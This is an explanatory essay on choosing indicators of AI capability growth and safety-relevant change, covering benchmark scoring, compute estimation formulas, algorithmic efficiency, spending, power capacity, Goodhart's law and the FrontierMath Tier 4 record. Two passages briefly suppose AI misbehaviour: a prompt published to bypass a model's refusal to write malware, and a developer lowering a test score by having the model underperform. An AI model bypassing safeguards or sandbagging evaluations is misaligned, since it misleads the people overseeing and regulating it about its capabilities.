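# Choosing indicators of AI capability growth and safety-relevant change

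## What an indicator of AI progress is and what it must do

An indicator of AI progress is an observable quantity from which people infer something about artificial intelligence that they cannot observe directly. Common indicators are the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, company spending on data centres, scores on standard tests (benchmarks), revenue, numbers of users and counts of accidents. An indicator's target quantity is what an observer hopes to learn about from it. For a forecaster this is usually general capability, meaning the range of tasks the best systems can do and how well they do them. Governments and safety researchers also want to know about the risk of serious harm.

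No instrument directly measures AI capability growth or safety-relevant change. Nobody can try a system on every task, so a benchmark samples a few hundred or a few thousand questions, though we mostly want to know how the system performs outside the sample. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public record on 62 selected AI systems, therefore separates a system's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy over the whole population of questions that the set represents. Even the second is only accuracy at answering questions. When a person passes the bar exam, we credit them with the other abilities a lawyer needs, such as keeping track of a case for months, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not go together in a machine.

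Risk is harder to measure because it concerns events that mostly have not happened. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% each year, there would still be about a 60% chance of none in ten years, so a decade without one would be weak evidence of safety.

### From inputs to effects

The quantities people measure belong to successive stages of building and using AI. Inputs (computing power, money, data, skilled staff) go into building a system, the system has some capability, people use that capability, and its use has good and bad effects. Costa describes much the same sequence, in which a deployed system turns resources into behaviour, which interacts with people and institutions to produce outcomes.

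Inputs, capability, use and effects are only loosely linked, as learning to drive shows. Forty hours of lessons usually make a better driver than ten, but pupils and teachers differ, so hours alone don't measure skill. Similarly, better methods in AI can get more capability out of the same amount of computing. Capability doesn't determine use either. A skilled driver who lives beside a railway station may hardly drive, and a powerful AI system that its developer has not released has no customers. The same amount of use can also have different effects. Of two people who each drive 10,000 miles a year, one may deliver medicines while the other sits in traffic, and either may hit a cyclist. A 2025 McKinsey survey, cited in Lopopolo (2026), *A 50-year-old economics law explains why AI tokenmaxxing was always going to fail*, found that 88% of respondents' organisations used AI in at least one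 business function, but only 39% of respondents reported any effect on enterprise-wide earnings.

An indicator that moves before its target quantity is a leading indicator, and one that moves after it is a lagging indicator. Driving lessons lead driving skill, and insurance claims lag it. The same indicator can lead one target and lag another. AI companies' revenue lags what their systems can do, since customers buy a system after it exists, but it may well lead the effects on employment. Earlier indicators are usually less reliable. Spending on a data centre comes long before anyone uses the system trained there, so a lot can happen in between to break the connection.

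### Capability growth and safety-relevant change

Capability growth is change over time in what the best AI systems can do. Safety-relevant change covers dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers, as well as how systems behave, the harm they cause, and people's ability to oversee AI development. The two overlap, since a system that becomes better at programming may also become better at writing malicious programs, but either can occur without the other.

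An AI system's capability and the danger it poses can change independently. Chess programs overtook the human world champion in 1997 and have become far stronger since, without putting anyone in danger. Now suppose that a developer trains its model to refuse requests for malicious software, and someone publishes a prompt that bypasses the refusal. Many more people can now use the model to attack computers, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Its benchmark scores, such as those in mathematics, would stay the same, so an observer who tracked only those scores would miss the new danger.

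A general capability score therefore cannot also serve as a safety measure. Costa notes that safety measures can matter a great deal to a decision without rising or falling steadily with general capability, and separates tests of what a system tends to do from tests of what it can do.

### What a test score depends on

People often quote a benchmark score as if it belonged to the model, in the way that a weight belongs to a parcel. It is closer to an examination mark, which depends on the candidate but also on the paper, on whether calculators were allowed, on the time limit and on who did the marking. Costa writes this out as an equation, which in simpler notation reads:

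$$S = f(A,\ \text{test},\ \text{procedure},\ \text{compute},\ \text{grader}) + e$$

Here *S* is the score, and *A* is the underlying ability of a particular model on a particular date, which may be several abilities. The function *f* converts that ability into a score under the stated conditions: the test and its version, the procedure for prompting and running the model, the computing allowed while it works, and who or what does the grading. The last term, *e*, is error. The equation shows how many things must stay the same before a rise in *S* can count as a rise in *A*; Costa does not fit it to data.

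Each of these can change in practice. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has a successor called MMLU-Pro with different questions, more demanding reasoning and a different set of answer options, so scores on the two are not comparable. The harness (the software, tools and settings that testers use to run the model) may or may not let the model search files or check its own work. Inference compute is the computing that a trained model uses on a task. With enough of it for a long chain of reasoning or several attempts, a model may solve problems that it would otherwise miss. Costa cites an experiment in which the same answers received different marks when researchers replaced the language model that graded them with another. The date matters partly because companies update the systems behind an unchanged product name, and partly because test questions get onto the internet and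 then into the training data of later models.

### Order and distance

Suppose that all these conditions do stay fixed, and that one system gets 60% on a mathematics test and another gets 40%. The first gave 50% more right answers, made a third fewer mistakes, and had 2.25 times the odds of answering a question correctly (3:2 against 2:3). All three descriptions are correct, and there is no particular reason to treat any one of them as the amount by which the first system is better at mathematics. If the examiner doubles the length of the test by adding easy questions that both systems get right, the scores become 80% and 70%, and the first system's lead in right answers falls from 50% to about 14%, although neither system has changed.

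Only the order stays the same, with the first system ahead on every one of these counts. A scale that supports only statements about order is an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, one unit means the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. (Celsius does not support ratios, because its zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.) Benchmark percentages are interval measurements of the number of questions answered, but they can safely be treated only as ordinal measurements of capability.

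The distinction matters because many questions about AI are about distance. Progress is speeding up, for example, only if this year's step was larger than last year's, and an ordinal scale can't show the size of a step. Costa's comparison of six systems that had taken both MMLU and MMLU-Pro shows how much a result can depend on the choice of units. A gap of 10 percentage points between two systems on MMLU corresponded to a gap of about 13 on MMLU-Pro, so the new test seemed to spread the systems further apart. When the same results were converted to the logarithm of the odds, the gaps on the two tests were about equal. These figures are weak evidence, because there were only six systems and the tests differ in content, but no amount of data would settle which units are right. Researchers have built scales that are meant to do better, though these also rest on assumptions about what a unit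 is. They include capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks into one score, and time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a system can complete.

### Goodhart's law

An indicator can also lose its meaning because people start using it to guide their decisions. The classic statement of this problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many looked for an intermediate quantity they could manage. They chose the money stock, which until then had kept a fairly stable relation to national income.

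Economists at the Bank of England had equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper, Hacche estimated such equations on data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than its equation predicted in nine of the ten. In eight of those quarters the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the old relation still holds. The equation for narrow money had only two errors that large. Hacche attributed the failure mainly to a 1971 reform, in which the Bank ended its ceilings on lending and banks began to compete for large deposits.

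Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law, that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

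*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own and that a blog on central banking reposted, describes the law as having begun as a humorous aside based on only limited observation. The writer grants that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships anyway. But he found it remarkable that, in most countries, the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had targeted.

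This can happen without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices births follow sales of wedding rings by a year or so, and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears even though it had been real. People may also manipulate the result deliberately, and the 2018 account adds that the authorities regulating them may see this and not intervene, because authorities who have set a target like to show success.

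### Six requirements

These difficulties suggest what to ask of an indicator before relying on it.

- Relevance to the target quantity: the indicator should move when the target moves and otherwise stay put. Lines of code fail as a measure of finished software, since a study of more than 100,000 developers that Lopopolo cites found that AI coding agents raised the number of lines by 741% and the number of releases by 20%.
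- Lead time: the indicator should move early enough for someone to act. A register of accidents fails here, because every entry in it comes too late to prevent the accident.
- Coverage of the systems that matter: published training compute fails, since Costa found no estimate for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample (those whose developers keep the trained model to themselves), including every one from 2026.
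- Room left on the scale: MMLU fails, because the leading systems all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them.
- Resistance to gaming: people who gain from a high value should not be able to raise it without changing the target quantity. Company leaderboards for AI use fail, since employees can climb them by running AI agents in circles.
- Comparability over time: a value from last year should mean what it means this year. Time horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fail without a conversion, since by Costa's estimate from seven systems a doubling on the old set of tasks corresponds to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one.

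Most of the series in these examples, including the last two, are still useful for some purposes. No indicator meets all six requirements, so the user has to decide which failures to accept.

### How a forecaster and a regulator would rank them

A forecaster typically wants to extend a trend line to the date at which it crosses some threshold. After relevance, comparability over time matters most, because a bend caused by a new version of the test will make the forecast date wrong. Room on the scale is next, since the scale has to reach the threshold. Costa wants anyone who publishes a dated forecast to state the version of the benchmark and how it links to earlier ones, the exact harness, grader and computing budget, and a plan for checking the method against past data. Lead time matters when the forecaster uses one quantity to predict another. Coverage can be less complete, provided that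 the data include the few leading systems. Gaming does damage mainly when the amount of it changes over time. If every developer's scores are five points too high every year, the line is too high but its slope is right.

A regulator has to decide about particular systems, often before their release, and attaches consequences to the result. Relevance still comes first, but it now means relevance to harm rather than to general capability. Resistance to gaming moves from near the bottom to near the top, because a legal duty that begins at a certain value creates the pressure that Goodhart described, whereas a forecaster who only watches a number creates little. Coverage also rises, since the one developer missing from the figures may be the one whose system causes harm. Lead time only has to be long enough for an intervention. Comparability with scores from three years ago matters less for deciding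 whether a system is over the limit today, and even a test on which the best systems already score near the maximum will work if the limit is well below that. These rankings follow from the two jobs as described; actual regulators may weigh the criteria differently.

The regulator's position also affects which indicators are available. In 1969 the British Treasury wanted figures for overdrafts that banks had promised but customers had not yet drawn, since a promise of credit comes before the borrowing. Goodhart (2014) recounts in *Competition and Credit Control* that the heads of the big banks refused. They said the figures would be worthless as "lead indicators", and they strongly suspected that the authorities would later control the total directly. Goodhart thinks they were right to suspect this. He sympathised with the banks at the time, partly because a commitment to lend was so "intangible,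 nebulous" that they could easily have evaded any control based on it.

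## Measuring inputs: compute and spending

Inputs come earliest in the chain from resources to effects. Forecasters have watched training compute most closely. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and if that continued, such models could use about 3,000 times as much by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of AI models, gives the same rate for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

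### Estimating training compute

Some developers publish the figure. For the others, outsiders have to work it out, usually by one of two methods that Epoch AI describes in *Estimation*. The method it prefers counts operations from the size of the model and the amount of data:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts only the parameters in use.

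The original Transformer, the 2017 language model whose design most current systems follow, had 213 million parameters. It trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The two results agree well by the standards of this field. The formula's result is higher mainly because some of the parameters sit in a table from which the model looks up values without doing any arithmetic.

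The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI wrote that training its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation and the number format, which affects the peak speed.

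When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores it knows, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI used this procedure to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Using such estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular, and Epoch AI advises excluding them from studies of that kind.

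Each estimate in the database has a confidence label that indicates its 90% interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. At fivefold annual growth, a factor of 3 is about eight months of progress and a factor of 31 is a little over two years. The data can therefore show growth over a decade quite well, but they often can't show which of two rivals used more compute in the same year.

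### Why forecasters favoured it

Compute became popular because of the scaling laws, regularities that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported in 2020 and 2022. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites both papers as its reason for collecting the figures. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its average error at this (the loss) falls smoothly as compute rises. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the law as

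$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the part of the loss that more training can remove, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Under such a law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same fraction. Fogelson and colleagues put the price of halving it at about 90 times as much compute, which would take a little under three years at fivefold growth. They also show that, on a test where each answer needs a long run of correct tokens, the share of wrong answers should fall roughly in line with the loss once that share is small.

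This let developers predict the performance of an expensive model from a few cheap ones. It also gave observers lead time, because a developer fixes the compute budget before training starts, and outsiders can often estimate it from the company's chips months before anyone can test the model. Compute also has no maximum score, and its unit, the operation, stayed roughly the same between 2018 and 2026, though Epoch AI does not adjust for chips' newer use of shorter, less precise numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), counts compute trends among the forecasting inputs with real predictive signal, on the grounds that they follow from the economics of hardware.

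Even so, the trend in compute could change if the factors behind it change. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this trend. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. Someone tracking only training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

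The explanation is how OpenAI divided training between two stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have needed more experiments, data and time,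 and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The indicator therefore fell while the total compute it was supposed to represent probably rose.

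GPT-5 was also less of an exception than it first appears. Most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. The two trends differed because the largest models were not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, did not clearly outperform its rivals. A forecaster who applies the fivefold growth rate to the best systems will therefore overstate their compute.

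Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months by one estimate, so it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further gains would then need bigger budgets again. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but checking the prediction requires a compute estimate, which Costa could not find for any closed 2026 model in his sample.

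Training compute leaves out other things that now matter more, such as inference compute. Developers also use large models to write training data for small ones, or train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied while using about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

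### Algorithmic efficiency

A given amount of compute also buys more each year, as researchers find better designs, training methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year. Multiplying physical compute by the efficiency gain gives effective compute, the amount that a developer would have needed with the old methods. If physical compute grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *a*, then after *t* years

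$$\text{growth in effective compute} = (g \times a)^t$$

With *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, effective compute grows 15-fold in a year and 225-fold in two. With *a* = 6, it grows 30-fold in a year and 900-fold in two. Physical compute grows only 25-fold over the two years, so most of the result depends on *a*, which nobody can observe.

How Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at 6 shows why it is so hard to pin down. They give each model a single capability score, built from many benchmarks, and relate it to training compute *F*:

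$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

The constant *k* is the gain from extra compute when methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimate *k* by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family shares one training recipe. The average *k* is 0.168. Among the best models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that efficiency improved by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Efficiency is thus the improvement left over after accounting for compute. Because *k* is inside an exponential, modest differences in *k* produce large differences in the efficiency estimate. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50.

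*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running models to a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. The factor drops to about 3 when the data are restricted to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and the fall in hardware prices is divided out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that the compute required halves every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year) and a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the first figure is based on the price of running models, the second on the compute needed to train them, and the third on one insider's impression.

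The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a study of models from 2023 to 2025 by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights implies a factor of 60. Both figures measure progress in matching capabilities that already exist. Distillation helps a great deal with that, but much less with building a model better than any before it.

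Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the task. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports gains of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on text prediction and general-knowledge tests, but apparently more than 10 times a year in mathematics and coding. Extrapolating from too few models can also give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, over a year.

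Evidence also suggests that algorithmic progress has no single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older neural network design. The total gain from the innovations it tested was about 8-fold for models of around 10¹⁵ FLOP, but it grew with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the change to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain at 2023 compute levels, and most of the rest comes from training on more data relative to model size. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the larger figures depend on a very long extrapolation. If they are right, the two factors in the effective-compute formula are not independent, because some of the measured progress in algorithms came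 from growth in compute and would slow if that growth slowed.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | Effective compute after two years, with compute growing 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2x (Epoch AI's conversion) | Training, extrapolated from small experiments | about 125x |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3x | Cost of running open models | 225x |
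| Ho and colleagues | 6x (range 1–50x) | Training, best models of each period | 900x |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10x (80% interval 2–50x) | All training, including post-training | 2,500x |
| MIRI | 16–60x | Catching up with existing capability | 6,400–90,000x |

The last column exaggerates the practical disagreement because capability in Ho and colleagues' data rises with the logarithm of compute, and on a logarithmic scale 900x is only about a quarter further along than 225x. I would not use the catch-up figures to forecast the best systems.

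### Compute as a legal threshold

Legislators have used training compute to decide which developers have special duties. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

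The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer knows the figure from its own records, and a regulator can check it against chips and electricity bills. The figure is available before the model exists, and the EU act requires developers to notify the authorities once they know a model will cross the threshold. Only well-funded companies can afford runs of this size, so the rule spares small firms and universities. A developer that trains less to stay below the threshold usually gives up some capability, whereas it might lower a test score simply by having the model underperform.

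A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. At an efficiency gain of 3x a year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need about 10²⁴ in two years, and at 6x it will need less than 3 × 10²³. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and California's law provides for regular reviews of its definitions, but moving a threshold in either direction has drawbacks. A lower one would cover many more developers, and even at 10²⁶ Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will be covered by 2030. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on whether the harm requires a fixed level of skill or a lead over everyone else. If it requires only a fixed level, developers with small budgets will eventually reach it, and a compute threshold can only delay the harm. If it requires a lead, the danger stays with the largest spenders, whom the threshold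 does identify.

Critics also point out that there is no agreement on which compute to count. The EU act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately. Neither counts inference compute, which can make an unchanged model considerably more capable. Wider definitions can resolve the disagreement over training compute but can't account for inference compute, because the amount depends on whoever runs the model.

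The poor quality of public compute estimates matters less for a legal threshold than for a public indicator. An outsider who infers from test scores that a model used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP can't tell whether it actually exceeded 10²⁵, but the developer can check its own logs.

Critics also object that compute doesn't measure danger, since a small model trained on biological data might be more hazardous than a huge one that writes advertising copy. Supporters reply that the threshold only selects models for closer examination, and the EU act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and lets developers contest the designation of models above it. I find this reply convincing where real testing follows. Without testing, the threshold becomes a substitute for risk assessment, which it isn't good enough to be.

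### Spending

Spending is easier to find than compute, because listed companies have to report it. The figure that gets the most attention is capital expenditure, the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. The 2026 figure is the sum of the companies' plans as they stood after the first quarter.

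A rise in spending is not the same as a rise in equipment. Suppose that hardware prices went up by 20% over the year. Then

$$\frac{1.77}{1.20} \approx 1.48$$

and the companies would get about 48% more hardware for their 77% more money. The 20% is an assumption for illustration, and the right price index depends on the question. Someone interested in compute needs the price of a unit of computation, which can fall while the price of a server rises. If it fell by 25%, the same budgets would buy 136% more compute.

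The total also covers ordinary cloud servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. If AI's share of the four companies' spending rose from 60% to 75%, for example, spending on AI would grow by 121%, from $246 billion to $544 billion, compared with 77% if the share stayed constant. Both shares are hypothetical, but anyone who quotes the total as AI investment is also assuming a share.

Even the spending on AI does not all go toward building better models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory used about 15%. The rest served other purposes, such as recommending videos and posts or supplying outside cloud customers. Research spending by the leading developers is a closer measure of progress at the frontier, but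 it is harder to get. The figures of $5 billion and $9 billion for OpenAI's research compute come from press reports of its projections, and the 2024 figure depends on how one spreads the cost of chips over their working life.

Chip sales are a more physical measure. Researchers usually convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's cumulative sales at more than 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the revenue, so sales lead use only slightly. Sales figures don't show who ends up using the chips or for what purpose.

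Chip sales, capital expenditure and computing bills overlap, so they should not be added together. When Microsoft buys an Nvidia chip and rents it to OpenAI, the same chip appears in Nvidia's sales, Microsoft's capital expenditure and OpenAI's computing bill.

### Power capacity

Electrical power helps link spending to compute. A data centre can't run more chips than its power supply allows, and large sites take years to build, so power capacity gives some warning of how much compute is coming. For example, Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* forecast that no data centre would have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

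Power capacity also indicates a company's total compute, which the size of its final training run no longer does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes OpenAI as the only leading developer to have published its capacity over time, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added matched Nvidia's sales mix. By this estimate, OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, from about 103,000 to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, while its power capacity grew 9.5-fold. Newer chips do more work per watt, so power alone understates the growth of compute. Power figures also don't distinguish research from serving customers, and OpenAI's compute was divided about evenly between the two in 2025.

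The conversion is uncertain, partly because a stated gigawatt may cover the computers alone or also the cooling and other equipment around them. But its result can be checked against spending. Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025 from OpenAI's reported cloud bills, very close to the estimate from power. For the end of 2024, the estimate from the bills is about a third higher than the one from power.

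The two indicators give different estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it, since many of its chips are Amazon's and Google's own designs. The memo's figure may also be wrong, since it is a competitor's estimate. Epoch AI also examined individual sites and concluded that two Amazon campuses probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents, not counting the other chips it rents from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's final estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100 equivalents, about two-thirds of OpenAI's total.

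## Measuring capability with a single benchmark

A benchmark tests a system directly, whereas compute and spending measure what went into it. The benchmark's makers need a fixed set of tasks (items), a way to recognise a right answer, and a harness for the models to work in.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians, is a good example because its makers have documented its faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem, and then submits a short program that returns its answer. Each problem scores one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. Tier 4, the hardest part, began with 50 problems, two public and 48 private.

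The score is the share of right answers, *p*, and its precision depends on the number of items, *n*:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 38% on 48 problems has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If two models score around 50% on such a test, the gap between them must be about 20 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 770 problems. Comparing the models problem by problem can detect smaller gaps, but 48 problems are still too few to distinguish models of similar ability.

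### What to check before adopting a benchmark

Headroom is the difference between the best current score and the highest attainable one. The highest attainable score is often below 100%, because right answers to faulty items can be marked wrong. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system scores about 90%, and a system at 80% has about 10 points of headroom rather than 20.

The spread of difficulty among a benchmark's items determines how the score changes as systems improve. If all the items are about equally hard, scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, and they don't show how far a system is above or below that level of difficulty. A forecaster needs some items that today's weaker systems can solve and some that the best ones can't.

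Private test questions guard against contamination, the leaking of questions or answers into training data. But some AI developers may still have access to them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20.

The share of faulty problems in a benchmark is easy to underestimate. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account, says that early reviews found faults in about 5% of FrontierMath problems, but that the eventual figure was 42%.

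Finally, a human baseline helps readers interpret the score. About 40 strong undergraduates and experts attempted 23 problems from FrontierMath's easier tiers in a contest at MIT. The average score was 19%, and together they solved 35%. These results depend on who took part and how long they had, so they are only a reference point for those tiers.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 from launch to saturation

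Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the best launch-day score as 6.25%, or three of the 48 private problems, by OpenAI's o4-mini. (The Chinese outlet QbitAI later put it at about 5%.) *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reports that most leading models scored zero. A forecaster could conclude that nearly all of these problems were too hard for the models at the time, but not much else. The 95% interval around three out of 48 runs from about 2% to 17%, and the test can't rank the models that scored zero.

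In October, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that this lead was not statistically significant. A second GPT-5 Pro run also solved six, but only four were the same problems. Late that month, traders on Manifold gave a 50% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 10% and 20%. It was 19%, set by Gemini 3 Pro, and one more solved problem would have put it above that range. Epoch AI had marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's problems wrong because of connection failures.

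Longform's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record to 31% in January 2026. By then the test conditions had changed. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens from mid-November, because they were running out more often, and reran only some of the recent models. In January it also repaired two faulty problems, which could be worth up to 4 points because GPT-5.2 Pro got both right. The rise from 13% to 31% therefore combines better models, more inference compute and better marking, and the published scores don't show how much each contributed.

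GPT-5.4 Pro set the March record of 38%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the model's results on two groups of private problems. The model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of those OpenAI could see. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, so this is some evidence against it, although the groups are small and the difference was not significant. On one problem, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI allows web searches, so the answer counted, but it was weaker evidence of the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

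Progress seemed to be levelling off by April, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6%, less than two points above the March record. In May, Google DeepMind announced a score of 48% for its "AI co-mathematician", but Tech Jacks Solutions notes that the company reported the score itself, and the system ran without the compute limits applied to other models.

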